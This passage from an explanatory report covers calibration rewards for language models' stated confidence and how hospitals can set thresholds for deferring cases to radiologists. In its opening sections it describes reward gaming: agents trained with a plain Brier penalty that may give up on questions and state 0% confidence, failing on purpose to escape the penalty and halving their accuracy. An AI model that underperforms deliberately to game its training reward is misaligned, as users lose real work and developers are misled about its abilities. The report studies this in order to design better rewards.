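$$2p\beta_1(1-q)-2(1-p)\beta_2q=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{p\beta_1}{p\beta_1+(1-p)\beta_2}$$

This equals *p* only when β<sub>1</sub> = β<sub>2</sub>, unless *p* is 0 or 1. With *p* = 0.8, β<sub>1</sub> = 1 and β<sub>2</sub> = 2, it is 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, so the reward would train a model that is right 80% of the time to state 67% confidence. The main text of Xuan and colleagues' paper doesn't give the weights they used. Unequal weights would preserve the ranking, since *q* still rises with *p*, and Platt scaling could correct the shift.

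Tan and colleagues give a general test for such rewards. If a right answer earns *f*(*q*) and a wrong one earns *g*(*q*), honest confidence is best only if

$$\frac{f'(q)}{1-q}=-\frac{g'(q)}{q}$$

at every level of confidence, with neither side negative. For the margin-separated reward, the left side is 2β<sub>1</sub> and the right side 2β<sub>2</sub>, which again requires equal weights. To remove any incentive to fail on purpose, a right answer near 0% confidence must also earn at least as much as a wrong one. The plain version passes, though only with a tie, so in theory the problem that Xuan and colleagues describe should not tempt a model that states its confidence honestly.

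Models don't start out honest, however. The expected reward under the plain version can also be written as *q*(2*p* − *q*), which is negative whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the true chance of success. A model that states 90% on questions it gets right a quarter of the time earns −0.36 on average. It could earn 0.06 by learning to say 25%, but it could also escape the penalty by giving up and saying 0%. This may be what happened to some of Xuan and colleagues' search agents:

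| Qwen2.5-3B with search | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Plain Brier penalty | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The plain penalty gave by far the best calibration and ranking, but it halved accuracy on Natural Questions. An agent that gives up on a question can easily predict that its answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues used the same plain reward on the same base model without a similar drop in accuracy, perhaps because their model was given paragraphs to read and did not have to search. Because these results differ, anyone who trains with a calibration reward has to monitor accuracy as well as ECE.

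The margin-separated reward maintained accuracy while reducing ECE by 23% to 68% and raising AUROC by 6% to 17%, in relative terms, across three models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) and three sets of questions. The paper's headline results are the largest of these gains, both from Qwen2.5-3B. Its ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192 on SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions that the agents had not trained on, and its AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699 on Natural Questions.

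These agents were still poorly calibrated on the kinds of question they had trained on. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, their Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.35, and in all six cases a constant confidence equal to the agent's accuracy would have scored better. On SimpleQA-verified, all three agents beat that constant. Xuan and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling but fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to known outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show that training beats a fitted correction.

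### Scoring each step against the final outcome

It is often unclear whether a single step in an agent's trajectory is right, because many routes can lead to the goal. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore scores the confidence stated at every step against the outcome of the whole task. If the agent states 70% at step 3 and the task fails, that step receives a penalty of 0.7², or 0.49. This trains the agent to state the chance that the whole attempt will succeed.

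Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B "offline", on recordings of an untrained agent's attempts. AUROC over all steps rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85:

| | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after | Step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Text adventure games (TextWorld) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

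A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better on two of the three. But the trained confidence also contained information that those two measurements didn't. After Hathidara removed what they could predict, the trained confidence still had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5. The form of the calibration reward made little difference. On the shopping tasks, six versions, including one that isn't a proper scoring rule, had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training with no calibration reward.

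In the "online" experiment, the agent learned from its own attempts at the household tasks. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 under all four calibration rewards, and the success rate did not fall. Much of this improvement in ECE came from the agent learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run longer, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

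The early training steps give better evidence of a real improvement. Over the first three, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the tenth of the agent's steps where it was most confident, the share that came from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent had learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. It had not learned to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task under any of the four rewards, so none met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance. In a second online experiment, with the text games, the agent did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones during the first few training steps.

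Knowing which tasks will fail is the more useful skill for deferral, since a hospital's agent normally attempts each case once. But the untrained agent could already rank tasks by likely success fairly well after a few steps. Attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence gave a success rate of 36% before training and 35% to 36% after it. Training would help mainly if the hospital wants to hand a case to a radiologist before the agent starts work on it.

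### Training needs examples of doubt

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler than reinforcement learning. Developers pair each answer with a target confidence and train the model to reproduce it, as Lin, Hilton and Evans did with GPT-3 in 2022. Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study in April 2026, aiming to capture the information from ten repeated answers in a single stated confidence. He had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and set the target confidence for each question by how many answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

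The experiment failed. On new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The training set included only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low confidence targets. Almost every remaining target was 95%, and the model learned to state that confidence.

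Cacioli then put the removed questions back, a change he had not planned, and AUROC rose to 0.77. A control with the same targets shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.50, so the model had learned something about its own errors. But it now almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, and was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%. Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training. His probe on the original model's activations ranked answers slightly better without changing them.

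Reinforcement learning can suffer from the same shortage of doubt. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) points out that a model learns only from confidence values it actually tries. Suppose it states a particular value with probability π, that value earns *u* on average, and the model's overall average reward is *J*. The push that training gives to that value is then

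$$\pi\,(u-J)$$

If a model states 30% confidence only once in a thousand responses, training does almost nothing to reinforce that answer, even when it would earn a much higher reward than the usual 95%. Before training, each of the three reasoning models in the study stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one in twenty responses, even when its answers were wrong.

The paper reports training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward. ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise, because the model moved between a few high confidence values without learning when to use each. After training, its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10% lower. Across eight maths tests in the same paper, AUROC was still higher after this training (0.82) than before any training (0.72), so the reward seems to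 have taught the model something about its errors, even if the shortage of low confidence values limited the gain.

The proposed remedy is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of examples at every confidence level. Each example's target confidence is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response. The model learns to state low confidence from its wrong responses, but learns reasoning only from its correct ones, which addresses the concern behind Cacioli's filter.

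| Qwen3-8B | Maths: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Other questions: ECE | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Supervised round only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Calibration reward only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The combination also improved four other reinforcement-learning methods without lowering average accuracy. All the training questions were mathematical. On other subjects, the combination lowered ECE by about as much as on maths but raised AUROC by less than half as much. The supervised round alone worsened the ranking of answers to questions on those subjects.

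### Professional judgements

The best test on professional work used chest X-ray reports. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained Google's MedGemma 4B on 3,000 cases to state a confidence from 0 to 10 after each report. They used a logarithmic reward, which for a right-or-wrong judgement is ln *q* when the answer is right and ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. Its expected value is also highest at *q* = *p*. The reward has no correctness term, but it could not teach the model to write worse reports, because training adjusted only the confidence. The same group had introduced this approach for factual questions in *Rewarding Doubt* (2025).

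Each generated report received an automatic score from 0 to 1 based on a comparison with the radiologist's original. ECE measured against that score fell from 0.642 to 0.106. The reports scored only about 0.25 on average, so the model could have achieved much of this drop by stating low confidence throughout. The correlation between confidence and score, which is more informative, rose from 0.14 to 0.43. A probe trained on the same number of cases did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.121 and a correlation of 0.37.

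Three clinicians also rated 50 of the reports sentence by sentence. Against their average ratings, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.64 and ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.10. The improvement in ECE is too large to be due to chance, but with 50 reports the margin of error on each AUROC is around 0.15, so the ranking may not have improved.

In a second version, the model stated its confidence after every sentence. After training, the original report supported 42% of all sentences, 56% of those with a confidence of 8 or more, and 64% of those with a confidence of 10. Before training, it supported 45% of the sentences in each of those two confidence groups. The trained confidence could help a radiologist decide which sentences to read first. The radiologist would still need to read them all, because more than a third of the sentences with a confidence of 10 lacked support, and only 53 of about 6,300 sentences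 received a 10.

There is less evidence from other professions. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the logarithmic reward to train an agent that makes clinical decisions. No comparable test seems to exist for legal analysis, peer review or text coding. Training in these fields would be harder because the reward requires a verdict on every answer. If the verdicts come from one coder, the model will learn to predict that coder's opinion, including any mistakes.

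### Frontier models

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after test of a calibration reward on a frontier model. Most of the experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The largest model, in *CALIBER* (2026), had 30 billion. The paper's method gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration at 7 billion parameters, but at 30 billion it only matched the best alternatives on ECE. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares frontier models, which it only prompted, with a 4-billion-parameter model that it trained.

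The gains could be smaller in frontier models, some of which already rank their answers well without any training by the user. They could also be larger if stronger models have better internal signals of their errors, which training could teach them to use. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found signs that the plain Brier reward works by making better use of information the model already has. Developers may well train their commercial models this way, which might explain why some recent ones are much better calibrated than others. Developers don't disclose whether they do, so a hospital that rents such a model can judge the training only by testing the model's stated confidence.

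## Using confidence to decide what an expert must check

An organisation that uses stated confidence to decide when to defer to an expert has to choose a threshold. An expert checks each case where the system's confidence is below the threshold, and the system's answer stands in the rest. The best threshold depends on the system's accuracy and on the costs of errors and reviews, and some systems have no threshold worth using.

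### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of a review. Accepting the answer costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. A review costs *c*, provided that it finds and corrects any error. Accepting is therefore at least as cheap when (1 − *p*)*L* ≤ *c*, which rearranges to

$$p\ge 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $400, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 1 − 20/400, or 95%. Doubling the cost of an error to $800 raises the threshold to 97.5%.

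The threshold can be low when errors cost little relative to review. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, used moderators' time and pay to calculate the cost of review as about 0.64 times the cost of an error. With that ratio, the formula gives a threshold of 36%, so accepting some answers that are more likely wrong than right would cost less on average than reviewing them.

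The formula uses the real chance of being right, which may be far from the stated confidence. In the earlier test on 1,000 scans, the hospital's system stated 95% confidence on 600 of them and got 85% of those right. A hospital that trusted the stated 95% would accept all 600 and review the other 400. At $400 per error and $20 per review, the 90 errors among the accepted scans would cost $36,000 and the reviews would cost $8,000. The total would be $44,000, compared with $20,000 for reviewing all 1,000 scans.

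One threshold may not suit every answer, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose a hospital would do up to 100 expert reviews to prevent one missed tumour, but only 10 to prevent one false alarm. It should then require 99% confidence to skip the review of a "no tumour" answer and 90% for "tumour visible". *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes another case, a tool for detecting AI-written peer reviews, where falsely accusing a human reviewer is worse than missing a machine-written review.

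The assumption that review finds every error is generous. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, relaxes it with a term *r*, the chance that an answer is still wrong after review:

$$p\ge 1-r-\frac{c}{L}$$

With the same costs and an *r* of 5%, the threshold falls from 95% to 90%. This version suits a radiologist who reads each scan afresh and has a fixed error rate. A radiologist who only checks the system's label may instead miss a fixed share *m* of the system's errors. The threshold is then 1 − *c*/((1 − *m*)*L*), or about 93% if she misses 30% of them. In both versions, the threshold is lower when the reviewer is less accurate, because each review prevents less expected loss.

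### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system's answer stands without review. The hospital's system uses only three confidence values, so there are four possible policies:

| Stated confidence needed for acceptance | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Errors accepted | Errors sent to the radiologist | Cheapest policy when an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
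| None accepted | 0% | – | 0 | 205 in 1,000 scans | more than 6.7 reviews |
| 95% | 60% | 85.0% | 90 | 115 in 400 scans | 4 to 6.7 reviews |
| 85% or more | 90% | 81.7% | 165 | 40 in 100 scans | 2.5 to 4 reviews |
| Any | 100% | 79.5% | 205 | 0 | less than 2.5 reviews |

No threshold on stated confidence would make the answers the hospital accepts 95% accurate. Recalibration wouldn't help, since it would only relabel the top band as 85%. Accepting only "no tumour" answers from the top band would also fall short, since these were 92% accurate in the earlier example. To reach 95%, the hospital needs a more accurate system or a better signal of which answers are correct.

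Stated confidence can still help a radiologist with limited time choose which scans to check. The 400 scans below the top band contain 115 errors, compared with about 82 in a random 400. If she can check only 100, the lowest band contains 40 errors, compared with about 20 in a random 100. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should also depend on how much harm each error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it and how long that would take. In its benchmark, ranking answers by all these factors did better on one measure than ranking by risk of error alone, but the two methods nearly tied on another measure when reviewers could check 20% of the answers. The result also relied on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix.

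The hospital's problem can be more extreme in real systems. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured how many answers could safely be accepted using each of several confidence signals. They tested Google's small Gemma 2 2B on 10,705 questions, nearly all about a passage the model was given, and it answered 81% correctly.

| Signal | ECE | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
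|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |

Stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three signals but couldn't meet even the 90% target. It took only eight distinct values, and the answers with the highest value were not accurate enough. The probe had the worst calibration before recalibration, but at the 95% target, 43% of the answers it sent to reviewers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Results from a 2-billion-parameter model are a poor guide to how useful frontier models' stated confidence can be. In the mouth-disease study, Claude Opus 4.7 would have met even the 97% target with a confidence threshold of 50%, at 91% coverage.

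### Thresholds need known outcomes

The stated confidences alone don't show where to set the threshold. In Demir's October 2026 pilot on legal citations, a 90% threshold cut GPT-6 Luna's wrong picks to about the same level as letting a separate decision model veto its answers. But he notes that such a threshold "has to be found on labeled data". A lawyer might reasonably have guessed 80% instead, which would have let through most of the model's wrong picks. Those picks had an average confidence of 91%, which is possible only if more than half of them were at 80% or above.

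In his main study, Demir scored each policy by adding up unnecessary reviews and wrong citations, counting each wrong citation as 1, 5 or 10 unnecessary reviews. He knew of no study that had measured the true ratio. When a wrong citation counted ten times as much, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less.

One of his policies needs no threshold. It accepts an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a cheap decision model, pplx-decider, picks the same option. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A law firm could adopt this rule immediately without labelled cases, but it would need them to measure how many errors get through.

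A threshold that works on one set of cases may fail on another. Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe, without refitting it, to six other question sets, on which the model was right 65% of the time. Answers that scored at least 0.5 were 95% accurate on the original questions but only 88% accurate on the new ones. Even with a new threshold chosen using the new answers, the probe could select only 21% of them at 95% accuracy, a third of the share it had selected from the original set.

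### How many cases a safety claim needs

Suppose that every accepted answer in a test turns out to be right. If the true error rate were *e*, the chance of *n* right answers in a row would be (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *e* once this chance is no more than 5%, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}$$

A claim of less than 5% errors takes 59 accepted cases, and a claim of less than 1% takes 299. For less than 0.1%, Lonkar calculates about 2,995. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of error-free cases. Any error in the test raises the requirement:

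| Errors seen among accepted cases | Cases needed to claim under 5% | Cases needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Only accepted cases count, so a system that accepts 60% of scans needs about 500 scans to produce 299 accepted cases. Claude Opus 4.7 got all 88 of its high-confidence mouth diagnoses right, but this supports only the claim that its error rate on such diagnoses is below about 3.4% for patients like those in the study.

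Even a system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through the minimum 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. A fair test therefore needs more cases and must allow for a few errors, and the hospital should fix both numbers beforehand.

Hospitals often include several scans of the same patient, which aren't independent, or make several claims at once, which increases the chance that at least one is wrong. Both raise the requirement further. If the hospital wants to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% in all of five patient groups, it can make a simple correction by allowing each claim a 1% chance of being wrong instead of 5%. Each group then needs 459 accepted cases with no errors.

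### Letting the model decide when to abstain

Instead of applying a threshold itself, the hospital could tell the system what errors cost and let it decline to answer when it is unsure. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models do this sensibly. Their prompts offered one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, with λ as high as 100. Answering is worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*)λ is at least zero, or

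$$p\ge\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is the deferral threshold with *c*/*L* equal to 1/(1 + λ), because abstaining scores one point less than a right answer and an error scores 1 + λ points less. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is at least 99% sure.

The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, so higher confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, so it should have declined most questions. Its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest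 consistency of the ten models, at 62%. It often stated enough confidence to justify answering, but its answers were usually wrong.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. This improved all ten models' scores. On a scale where −1 means roughly the full penalty on every question, GPT-5 nano rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The threshold was right for the penalties, but the models' stated confidence was too high for it to work. A user would first have to recalibrate the stated confidence against known outcomes, and might then find that almost no answers meet the threshold.

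There is evidence that a model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained more often on questions where its confidence, measured earlier, was lower. It answered about half the time when that confidence was 67.5%. When the prompt gave it a threshold, the model gave its own confidence about one and a half times as much weight as the threshold. As a result, it was too cautious when its confidence was very low and too willing to answer when its confidence was above 50%.

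The two studies used different models and measured confidence differently, so they don't directly conflict. It may also be easier for a model to follow a stated threshold than to work one out from a penalty. Newer models may do better at both, though The Decoder's report on RadLE 2.0's handover index shows that they differ from one another. For now, the safer design is to have the model answer every case and state its confidence, and have the hospital's software apply the threshold. The hospital can then see the model's answers on deferred cases and change the threshold without changing the prompt.

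### What displayed confidence does to the reviewer

Deferring cases to an expert works only if she catches the errors in them, and what she sees on the screen can affect whether she does. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study of how readers of chest images respond to a model's advice. Researchers at Seoul National University Hospital ran the study, and *Radiology* published it in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 cases, first alone and then with a suggestion and a written rationale from one of two models. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images and was right 27% of the time.

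Readers made appropriate use of the advice more often when the model was confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds of an outcome are twice as high. The study randomised which model a reader worked with, not how confident the model was, so the first result doesn't show that displaying confidence improves decisions. If confident suggestions were right more often, even a reader who accepted everything would have done better on them. The link with model confidence was weaker among more expert readers, perhaps because they relied more on their own reading.

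Good rationales made readers less likely to reject right suggestions but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. In one case, the model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma for a mass in a woman's chest wall. Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the suggestion. Greater expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, and readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer.

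For direct evidence on displayed confidence, the best source here is an experiment with laypeople. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 US adults to judge from a short profile whether a person earned more than $80,000. Some worked alone. The others saw the prediction of a conventional machine-learning model, which was right on 32 of the 40 profiles. The groups differed in what else they saw:

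| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, with a note that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. The 82.5% is also slightly above the AI's 80%, so confidence seems to have helped people decide when to overrule the AI.

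Showing people the AI's confidence also made them more likely to follow its wrong advice when that confidence was misleadingly high, which matters for deferral. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that its confidence was suitably low on four and misleadingly high on the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw the confidence had about 40% lower odds of following the wrong advice when confidence was low, but almost three times the odds when it was misleadingly high. Showing the AI's accuracy on similar people instead lowered the odds by 45% in the first case and made them 1.9 times as high in the second. The differences between the two displays were not statistically significant.

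In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), several of the same researchers apply this experiment's findings to doctors. They recommend showing doctors an AI's accuracy on similar cases, and describe this as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support that claim. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases followed its advice more often than people who saw only its prediction. Showing this accuracy may mislead people less in those cases than showing a confidence score, but the experiment was too small to tell. It also didn't test doctors or a language model.

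A hospital can reasonably use a model's stated confidence to choose which scans a radiologist checks, without showing her that confidence. In a review of the Seoul study, the radiology website RT Medical suggests that readers record their own diagnosis before consulting the model. That advice fits the finding about readers' own confidence, although the study didn't test whether the order matters.

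### A procedure before use

1. **Write down the decision.** The hospital should state what counts as an error, what errors and reviews cost, and the accuracy and coverage it needs. It should do this before it sees any results.

2. **Build a local test set.** The hospital should collect and mark its own recent cases as for any test of stated confidence. It should then divide the patients at random into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

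3. **Count results by band and subgroup.** The table of accuracy at each confidence level should be repeated for each label and each important group of patients. If the system is 97% accurate overall above some threshold but 85% accurate for children, the children's scans need their own threshold or a full review.

4. **Fix the threshold, then test it once.** The hospital should choose the lowest threshold that meets its target on the first set, and judge it on the second set by the lower end of the interval for accuracy. Thresholds tend to look better on the cases used to choose them. For one of the predictors that Alves and Vermeersch tested, a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy gave only 94.2% on other questions. If the threshold fails, Lonkar's rule is that nobody may loosen the target after seeing the errors, and the system doesn't qualify to work without review.

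5. **Test the reviewers too.** A sample of known system errors, mixed with right answers, will show what share the radiologists catch under normal conditions. That share belongs in the calculation of the threshold.

6. **Audit accepted answers at random.** Once the system is in use, the hospital learns whether it was right mainly on the cases that it defers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a study of deferral to experts with limited time, builds this into its model: an accepted answer brings no feedback on whether it was correct. Radiologists should therefore read a random sample of accepted scans, including those with the highest confidence, without knowing that the system's answer had already been accepted. If the error rate among accepted answers has risen to 5%, a sample of 59 will contain at least one error 95% of the time.

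7. **Retest after any change.** A new model version, a reworded prompt, a different scanner or a harder mix of patients can each invalidate the threshold. The retest needs fresh cases, and until it is complete, radiologists should go back to checking every answer.
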